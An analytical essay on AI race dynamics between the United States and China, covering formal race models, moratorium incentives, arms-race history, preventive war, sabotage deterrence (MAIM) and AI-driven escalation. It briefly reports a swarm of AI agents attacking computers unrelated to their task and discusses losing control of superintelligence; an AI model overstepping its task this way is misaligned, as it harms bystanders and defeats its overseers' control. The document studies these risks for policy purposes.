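When all teams have full information, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity (*e*) is 1. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level just over 0.3 below the leader's. Because it gets nothing if the leader wins, it will do this as long as it has any safety left to give up. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, and it then wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the runner-up gets something from the leader's success and gives up sooner, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a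 maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the lead is small and enmity is high.

The last row of the table is an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is modest, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though still worse than general ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information in cases like this and keeping it secret when enmity or the importance of capability is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Few governments could follow this advice, since they would already need to know a good deal about the race to judge whether information about it should be shared.

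Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the danger of public knowledge depends on a strong assumption in the older model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Their own model lets luck play a part, through a number *m* that they call decisiveness. With two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)), where *e* is now the mathematical constant (about 2.72), not enmity. A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time when *m* is 1 and 95% of the time when *m* is 10. As *m* grows, the model approaches the older rule that the higher score always wins.

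If two states learn that they are far apart in the race, they may compete less, but if they learn that they are nearly level, they may abandon safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, with little left to luck. When luck matters more, the calming effect is stronger because a state gains less by cutting safety a little further.

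Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive in this sense when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and not very decisive when developers must search among many ideas for one that works. A larger version of today's chatbots looks like an iteration. But a superintelligence might need ideas that nobody has had yet, and in that case a few months' lead on current models would not guarantee much.

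The actual size of the gap between states may matter, as well as what they know about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models risky technology races, finds that a lagging state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a larger gap makes the race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. If that is right, keeping China further behind could make the world safer or more dangerous depending on how hostile the two governments are, and trying to widen the gap may itself make them more hostile.

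Enmity can also fall without anyone changing their values. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues with a proposal for companies. Each company promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI, so losing the race is less bad. Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of the prize to causes that the loser considers 40% as bad as a disaster. Their effective enmity falls to 0.625. With *µ* = 2 and public capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%. The effect is smaller if the companies disagree about what counts as a good cause, so differences in values still matter. Money is also far easier to share than military power.

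### When would a state choose to pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the race model with the possibility of a trust dilemma and examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025. But the formulas are all in an appendix, where anyone can check them.

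Each of two states either pauses or races. Whether pausing pays depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap**, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage, *W***, which runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. Hostility between the states raises *W*, and benefits that spill over to the loser lower it.
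- **The cost of losing control, *C***, in units of what a safe victory is worth. Armstrong and colleagues made a disaster no worse than the triumph of a hated rival, whereas here it can be many times worse.
- **Uncertainty, *σ***, which determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, and that a state that pauses has none. A race between two states can end up in one of four "worlds". In *harmony*, losing control would be so harmful that both pause. In *preemption*, it would be less harmful, and both race because each fears the other's victory more than losing control of its own AI. In the *trust* world, each does what it expects the other to do. In *subversion*, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

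For two equally capable states, the formulas in the appendix give the values below. The last row, which is not in the paper, applies the trust threshold from the worked example to the paper's payoffs, assuming that losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

| | *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state pauses if its rival pauses when *C* is above | 1.59 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
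| A state pauses even if its rival races when *C* is above | 8.86 | 5.91 | 2.16 |
| Trust needed when *C* = 2 | 79% | 42% | 6% |

Roussel and colleagues map the four worlds for these three settings. On the maps that differ only in the winner's advantage, the area where both states would race shrinks when *W* falls from 1 to 0.7. The table shows the same effect for equal rivals, along with how much trust a pause requires. When the winner takes everything, each state must be 79% sure of the other before it pauses. If the loser can expect to keep 30% of the value of winning, 42% is enough. Two governments that could assure each other of a tolerable second place would therefore need much less trust in each other to pause.

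Doubling the uncertainty has an even larger effect. Roussel and colleagues interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that doesn't quite match their formulas, in which one of the two states always wins and more uncertainty only makes it harder to predict which. Racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning but creates the same added danger. The result is still useful and fits the finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues that less decisive races are usually safer.

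The subversion world is the hardest case for advocates of trust, because more trust makes no difference there. Suppose the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states do the same thing, and *C* is 2. The frontrunner then does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. The laggard already knows that the frontrunner will pause, and it races to take advantage of that. Since the United States is ahead, this gives Americans who distrust a joint pause a respectable argument, although it assumes that China would accept a 15% chance of losing control in return for a small chance of winning.

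The 15% is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% gave at least a one-in-ten chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They note that median forecasts of extinction are often nearer 5%. If the risk from racing is 5%, a mutual pause between equal rivals is stable only when *C* is above 2.93, compared with 1.59 at 15%. The other threshold falls from 8.86 to 5.16, because in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. A lower risk therefore makes the all-out race more likely in some cases and the unconditional pause more likely in others.

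*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a plausible reason why racing would be riskier. It uses a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI developer is safe as long as the capability it can handle safely stays above the capability it has built. Safety researchers learn partly by working with existing systems. If developers rush from one generation to the next, researchers have less time with each, and they will probably know less at every level of capability than if development were slower. This supports the assumption that racing increases risk, but doesn't show by how much.

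The pause in the model is also better than any pause a government could achieve in practice, because it removes the risk completely and one of the states still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence at the end. It is therefore closer to an agreement to proceed carefully than to a ban. A moratorium that reduced the risk from 15% to 10% would be much less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs to future work, but their formulas suggest what would happen if the states disagreed. In one example, two equal rivals have *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. One government thinks losing control would be 5 times as bad as victory is good, and the other thinks it would be only as bad as victory is good. The second government's estimate is below 1.59, the threshold under which a state races whatever its rival does. The worried government would have joined a pause,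 but it races too because its estimate is below 8.86, the threshold under which a state races if its rival does. One unworried government is therefore enough to start a race between these equals, even though the other sees the danger. In this model, differences over values enter through *W*, and different forecasts of what AI will do enter through *C*.

The paper ends hopefully, arguing that losing control of AI is now seen as more harmful than it once was. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are reasonable signs of growing worry among researchers and voters, but much weaker evidence of how a president estimates the risks.

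### How far can anyone trust the models?

Models of the same race can give opposite results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players see coming second as infinitely bad, so they race however large the shared catastrophe is. The worked example gives the same result if defeat is made worse without limit, because the trust needed to hold back climbs towards 100% and no real government can be that sure of another. If players instead fear losing control without limit, they do not race. The mathematics between these extremes is sound, but nobody has measured how much American or Chinese leaders fear either outcome, so historical research and interviews may contribute more here than further theory.

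Most of these models also treat a country as a single person. A president facing an election in two years may gain from looking tough now, while a successor would have to deal with any disaster. Generals, ministries and party factions also have their own interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge these "nested games" but leave them out. The omission probably makes restraint look easier than it is, because the people who would benefit from a race are often well organised. Katzke and Futerman's argument about power at home has a similar gap, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence might not mind if it threatened American democracy, even though that would be bad for the United States.

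Restricting the model to two players is easier to defend. Only American and Chinese companies are at the frontier, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues extra competitors usually add to the danger. With many players, it also matters who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated populations of up to about a thousand developers who copy the strategies of successful neighbours. They considered a race in which skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is within reach. When everyone competed with everyone, unsafe development took over if the chance of disaster was between 33% and 78%, even though the group would have been better off with safety. Unsafe development was much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, as in real business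 networks. A regulator might therefore achieve a lot by persuading a few central companies. But in this model a disaster ruins only the developers who took the risk, and two superpowers are too few to form such a network.

The state models leave out companies, which are the most important missing players. OpenAI and Anthropic race against each other as well as against DeepSeek, and a government that prefers restraint still has to make its own companies slow down. Companies also have different incentives from states, because a company that causes a catastrophe can lose only what it has, while the rest of the world bears most of the damage. Relative to its possible profit, a company's *C* may be far lower than its government's. Two states could therefore be in a trust dilemma while their companies are in a prisoner's dilemma.

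*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that continually choose a speed between a full pause and an all-out race. The danger depends on how far the leading company's technology has moved beyond what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only a joint slowdown is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. These three cases closely match the preemption, harmony and trust worlds of Roussel and colleagues, even though the players here are companies and can change their choices over time.

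Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain. But racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can. Two companies with excellent safety teams could still race because each expects the other to, and a government that wanted them to stop would have to change that expectation or forbid racing.

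## Is there an AI arms race, and would winning it bring stability?

An arms race is a competition in which states build up their armed forces in response to one another. It has no fixed end and can last as long as the competitors can pay for it. The term "AI arms race" can refer to either of two contests. In one, armed forces are buying AI for drones, intelligence and planning, and nobody can say what winning would mean. In the other, companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and many people in Washington expect that contest to have a winner.

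### Does the label fit?

The United States and China are competing in military AI, though the sums are modest. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses AI to identify people and objects in drone video, and for the 2026 fiscal year it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. China publishes no comparable figure. CSET estimated in 2021 that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, but that figure is probably far too low by now. It also found that most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

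Total American investment in AI comes to more than $700 billion in 2026, most of it private spending on data centres. This is about fifty times the Pentagon's request. The comparison is rough, since the Pentagon's figure includes the drones themselves and the private figure includes ordinary cloud servers, but the gap would still be wide if the figures were off by a good deal. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small for the competition to count as an arms race in the usual sense, but he still worried that rivals would rush untested systems into service.

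Military budgets are a worse guide to an arms race in AI than to one in warships, because the same models and data centres can serve civilian and military users. Civilian spending therefore pays for a good deal of military capability. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each for work with models that the companies had developed mainly for other customers.

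The budgets are some evidence of motive, however. In an arms race, each side builds because the other does, so if one stops, the other can too. Google and Microsoft build data centres largely because customers pay for them, and they would keep building even if China closed every AI laboratory. Chinese policy also puts more weight on spreading AI through the economy, so the two states may not even have the same goal.

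*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also finds nothing yet like the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and notes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. A government that believed it was months from building a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell its rival the parts. The term "arms race" fits some military programmes, such as those for drones, but describes AI as a whole poorly.

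### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the label is also harmful. In the passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The danger is that the story becomes self-fulfilling. American officials who believe it loosen safety rules and restrict chip exports. Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold China down and spend more on their own AI, which the Americans then cite as proof that China is racing.

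Some of those who promote the idea of an AI race profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea while they sold to the armed forces. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. Rendall and colleagues think that some of the companies probably believe what they say, but they see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to sell exaggerated a foreign threat. In the best-known case, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful.

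There is at least a hint of the effect in China. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post about helping to build systems that would soon do his job as well as he could. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too", he wrote (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He believed other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and he particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But he is one researcher writing about competition between companies, and his post doesn't show what the Chinese leadership thinks.

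The usual reply is that this argument comes too late, because both governments now compete openly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. In October 2025 China's leaders issued recommendations for the next five-year plan that called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. China would still be pursuing those breakthroughs if an American president stopped using the word "race".

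Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept all of that. The chip controls made a Chinese chip industry urgent, as his argument would predict. It is harder for him to explain why China set its goal of becoming a main centre of AI innovation in 2017, five years before the controls. But that goal concerned industry, and nobody has found a Chinese plan of similar age for superintelligence. The most defensible version of his claim is that race talk has intensified an existing rivalry and turned more of it towards superintelligence. Nobody knows how much of the rivalry such talk explains, because there is no way to observe how China would have acted without it.

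### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races lead to war, and early evidence suggested a strong link. In 1979 Michael Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war. Only 3 of the other 71 disputes did.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace had counted each pair of states in a world war as a separate case, so two wars supplied most of his evidence. When Paul Diehl recounted in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and about three quarters of the wars had no mutual build-up before them. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made war more likely before 1945 but found little sign of this afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons had made states more careful.

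Even a solid correlation between arms races and war would not show that the races cause the wars, because states buy weapons when they expect a war. Charles Glaser argues that many arms races wasted money, worsened relations and raised the risk of war, but that some were sensible. A state that wants only security may have to build weapons if attackers have the advantage or if a new technology makes its existing ones obsolete. In such cases the dangerous situation causes both the race and the war.

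Samuel Huntington's 1958 distinction between arms races in numbers and in quality may matter more for AI. He argued that races in numbers are more likely to end in war, because the richer or more determined state slowly pulls ahead and the other sees its chance slipping away. In a race in quality, each invention resets the contest, so a state that is behind can hope to catch up in the next generation. AI has mostly been a race in quality, with new models every few weeks and Chinese laboratories a few months behind. Huntington's reason for thinking such races less dangerous would no longer hold if AI started to improve itself and the leader pulled away for good.

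History also offers some evidence on what happens to the winner of an arms race. Britain won its naval race with Germany, which by 1912 was moving money from battleships to the army, but the two countries were at war two years later. The race had helped push Britain towards France and Russia, and winning it did not reverse that. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not disarm the Soviet Union or persuade it to accept international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Neither case is very close to superintelligence, which might give its owner far more power than a four-year monopoly on a small stock of bombs. But both suggest that a lead in weapons leaves most of the underlying quarrel unresolved.

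### The case for one side's lead

Advocates of an American lead expect advanced AI to give whoever leads in it great power over everyone else, and they think governments differ enormously in what they would do with that power. In January 2026 Dario Amodei called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, described it as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On this view, the race matters because of these differences in values. Those who came second could tolerate a world led by democracies but not one led by autocracies.

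Anthropic argued in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. It also thought democracies could keep their lead. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, the paper cited an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips would supply only 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

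Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds safety to the case. He was alarmed that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task that summer. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (quoted in KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026), so in his view the slowdown must not let China overtake. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted Washington to keep the chip controls and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

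The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this part of the argument. In the model's race between fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, doubling the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likewise wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead would allow the United States to "cash in" part of it for safety.

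The American lead helps only if somebody uses it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend. Amodei cannot fix that by himself, though he is trying. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his sequel, from around the start of December, which proposes principles for American law, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Without a law like this, a wider American lead may just mean that American companies race each other further ahead.

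Chinese state media answered the first essay within days. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". According to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), the newspaper accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI to widen the gap, and then negotiate a slowdown. It added that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control" (Chen, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*). China Daily compared the agreement among American executives to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. It also argued that treating AI as a zero-sum game makes the shared risks harder to manage (extract in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*).

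None of these replies deals with what Amodei says about the Chinese state. The Global Times does not explain why anyone should be relaxed about a one-party government with the world's best surveillance tools. But its complaint about the order of events is a good one. If the United States weakens China before offering terms, China has to accept a bargain when it is weakest, from the government that has just worked to weaken it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism using the model of Roussel and colleagues. It places Amodei's essay in their subversion world, where the leader would pause and the laggard sprints. In that world, it notes, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By its count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

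American critics have challenged the first premise, that leading in AI means leading the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why models should matter so much more than factories, energy and alliances. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, called Anthropic's beliefs about China dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. In his academic work, Ding argues that great powers have risen more by spreading important technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. If he is right, a lead of several months in models matters much less than either Amodei or his Chinese critics suppose. But Ding's cases are the industrial revolutions, and AI may be able to help design better AI, which steam engines could not do for steam engines.

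The argument from values has a deeper problem. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the countries swapped, and would probably believe it. The official may be wrong. This objection does not assume that both sides are equally good, and it seems wrong to deny that elections and independent courts affect how a state uses power. But stability depends on what the side that falls behind will do, and that depends on its own opinion of the winner's values. It also has to worry about values the winner may adopt later. If an American lead lasted thirty years, it would pass to presidents nobody has heard of yet, and no one in Washington today can make promises for them.

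### What would the side that is losing do?

This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and a small calculation shows when it leads to war. Suppose China expects to fall behind. Suppose also that everything the two states dispute today is worth 1 and everything they will dispute later is worth 5 (the weight of the future). China's strength, meaning its chance of winning a war, is 0.6 now, and a war would do it damage worth 0.5.

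A war now would settle both today's disputes and the later ones, so it is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.5, or 3.1, to China. In peace, the United States could offer China at most everything in dispute today, worth 1. Later, China can count only on a share that matches its strength then. If its strength falls to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1 + 5 × 0.2, or 2.0, and China does better to attack. If its strength falls only to 0.5, peace is worth up to 3.5, and China does better to accept that offer.

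In general, a declining state attacks if

*w*(*p* − *q*) > (1 − *p*) + *c*

where *w* is the weight of the future, *p* its strength now, *q* its strength later and *c* the cost of war. The left side is the loss it expects. The right side is what it lacks today, which is the most a rival could still offer it, plus the cost of fighting. The first two rows of the table are the cases above, and the others change one number at a time.

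| Case | Expected loss | What it lacks today plus cost of war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength falls to 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | Attack |
| Strength falls to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Peace |
| Falls to 0.5, future weight of 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Attack |
| Falls to 0.2, war cost of 3 | 2.0 | 3.4 | Peace |

With the original weight and cost, the border lies at a strength of 0.42. Peace is compatible with a modest American lead but not an overwhelming one, which is a problem for the case for winning the race. A lead of a few months would not protect the world from Chinese AI, and a lead large enough to do so would give Beijing a reason to act before the United States gained it.

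The third row accounts for differences in values. If China's leaders think that a victorious United States would remake their political system, they care more about any future strength they lose. Doubling the weight given to the future is enough to turn the safe case into a war. Deep differences in values, the supposed reason for winning, therefore also make winning more dangerous.

Whether Beijing would start a preventive war depends heavily on what it believes about AI. If it sees a one-in-four chance that the American lead will cut its strength from 0.6 to 0.2, its expected strength is 0.5 and it keeps the peace. If it sees a one-in-two chance, its expected strength is 0.4 and it attacks. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control.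 An American official who convinces Beijing that the winner of the AI race will rule the world may therefore lead it to attack.

The fourth row is the main reason not to take the attack cases too literally. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and with the original weight of the future, a war cost above 2.6 rules out an attack even if China expects to lose all its strength. History also suggests that an attack is unlikely. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq could do little in return. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over what looks like harmless activity in a rival's data centres. They are less confident about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly improving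 itself at great speed, and they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be an obvious place for such a crisis to start.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Even where nuclear weapons make preventive war unthinkable, China could still gain by sabotaging the American project. Suppose sabotage has a 50% chance of keeping China's strength at 0.6, when it would otherwise fall to 0.2, and brings a loss of 0.2, including the risk of retaliation. The expected benefit is 1.0, which exceeds the 0.6 total of what China lacks today (0.4) and the loss from sabotage (0.2).

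In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and Wang then ran Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens a state because the rival could either use the AI to dominate it or lose control of the AI. Each state therefore has good reason to sabotage the other's attempt. It could start with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centre. If every state knows that its bid would meet this response, the paper argues, none will make one.

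Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the superpowers are already in this position and that the task is to make it more stable. They suggest that states make clear to each other how they would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities so that attacking them would kill fewer people. The strategy requires very little trust, which is a large part of its appeal.

Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, because an attacker would lose its own cities, whereas sabotage works mainly by denial, because a state seeking AI dominance would lose only its project. Sabotage is therefore a much weaker threat when the prize is large. If dominance is worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20, sabotage must stop the project more than 80% of the time to make the attempt not worth it. If dominance is worth 1,000, sabotage must succeed more than 98% of the time.

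Critics doubt that sabotage would be so reliable. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, questioned whether states could count on disabling AI projects that a rival can spread out and protect. Bombing would be surer, but Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also of RAND, and separately Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, pointed out the danger of bombing a nuclear power's territory. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, worried that if AI can improve itself within weeks, a state that waits for clear evidence of a rival's bid may act too late. He therefore wanted to set the threshold for intervention much earlier.

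But an early line exposes more ordinary research to attack. It would also be hard to tell sabotage from accidental failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. A frightened government could blame a rival for such failures, or a real saboteur could disguise an attack as one of them.

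Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They draw the line at AI research that runs without people, which would probably need huge data centres and would be hard to hide from spies. They also argue that deterrence has never needed certainty or perfectly clear lines, only enough risk to make the bid unattractive, and that the alternatives look worse. The point about certainty is fair for nuclear weapons, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is terrible. It applies to AI only if the bidder fears something worse than a sabotaged project, in which case the strategy depends on the danger of escalation between nuclear powers after all.

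Mistrust also weakens MAIM because a threat deters a state only if that state expects to be left alone when it complies. If Beijing thinks that Washington will sabotage its laboratories whether or not it makes a bid for AI dominance, it gains nothing by holding back. Better security against theft, which Amodei and the advocates of MAIM both want, also makes it harder for each side to see that the other is holding back. Both governments will probably feel the temptation to sabotage that MAIM describes. But MAIM can keep the peace only with good information and some reassurance, so it requires more trust than it first appears to.

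### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues bring these arguments together in their October 2026 triple-risk paper. A state that races to superintelligence may be overtaken, may provoke a war, and may lose control of what it builds. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new. It changes the argument about values, because a government that loses control of its AI cannot apply its values at all.

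They also doubt that the race would reward good values. Governments will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and those that put less effort into gaining power will lose ground to those that put in more. If several states are close to superintelligence and disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one decides the outcome for everybody. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that officials unwilling to accept second place might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

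The three dangers are harder to deal with together than separately because reducing one can increase another. Moving faster makes a project less likely to be overtaken but increases the other two dangers. Secrecy may protect a project from attack, but it also keeps out scientists who might spot a fault.

The paper reviews other people's research and offers no new data or model, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The third danger rests partly on a survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey measures opinion, and AI researchers have a poor record of predicting progress in their field. The claim that China is not racing to superintelligence relies mostly on China's public behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues admit. They say much less about what the United States should do if China starts racing.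 Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down, and the paper does not resolve it.

They do offer one proposal that needs no agreement with China. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a state that learns how to keep one under control should publish the method. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would also signal that the United States does not want a race.

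The comparison is imperfect because making an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for almost everything, including war, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed the training method behind ChatGPT partly as safety research, and it ended up making language models good enough to sell. An American official might reasonably share tests that detect deception in a model but hesitate to share techniques that would make a Chinese military system follow instructions more reliably.

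## How could AI systems turn a crisis between rivals into a conflict?

Governments choose to start preventive wars, but wars can also grow out of acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet fighters went after it. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

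Nobody has yet described in much detail how AI could turn a crisis into a conflict. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in November 2026 that there were still no concrete scenarios of AI errors triggering, escalating or prolonging a war. A concrete scenario has to include who does what, in what order, and why nobody stops it.

Four chains of events are plausible enough to examine. A chain can be no more likely than its least likely step, but even a small risk in each crisis accumulates over many crises. As an invented example, suppose a chain has four steps and each has a 30% chance of following from the last. The whole chain would occur in fewer than one crisis in a hundred, but the chance of it occurring at least once in fifty crises would be about one in three.

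### Faster decisions leave less time to check

According to Liao, the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. The Pentagon has a similar goal, "decision advantage", which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, describe as making better decisions faster than adversaries can counter them. This could go wrong as follows:

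1. One side shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding to it.
2. The other side fears being too slow and does the same.
3. A sensor or a program reports an attack that is not happening.
4. Officers respond before anyone finds the mistake.

In September 1983, without any AI involved, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. A faster AI system might have passed it up the chain of command before he could judge whether it was real.

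The fourth step is the weakest, because faster machines do not force a leader to hurry. A president whose submarines would survive any attack can wait, and Kennedy took six days to announce a response to the missiles in Cuba. This chain is therefore more plausible for a naval clash near Taiwan, where a captain who waits could lose the ship in two minutes, than for a decision to launch nuclear missiles. Cai similarly argues that AI's effect on strategic stability depends on several conditions, including how fragile relations between the great powers already are.

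### Staff rely too much on the machine

Suppose a military headquarters gives its planners a language model that summarises intelligence and suggests responses. The advice is usually good, so busy officers check less and less of it. Then the model misjudges an incident and recommends a strike, and the commander approves it, believing the staff have thought it through. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that such habits would effectively leave decisions to the model even if a person signed every order. They did not test whether officers behave this way.

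Soldiers have trusted faulty software before. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The software had classified both planes as missiles, and the crews had only moments to overrule it.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played American officials in a stand-off with Chinese boats near Taiwan. Each team had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Some teams learned that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on their choices. With so few teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though ideally a weapon's accuracy would have made a large difference.

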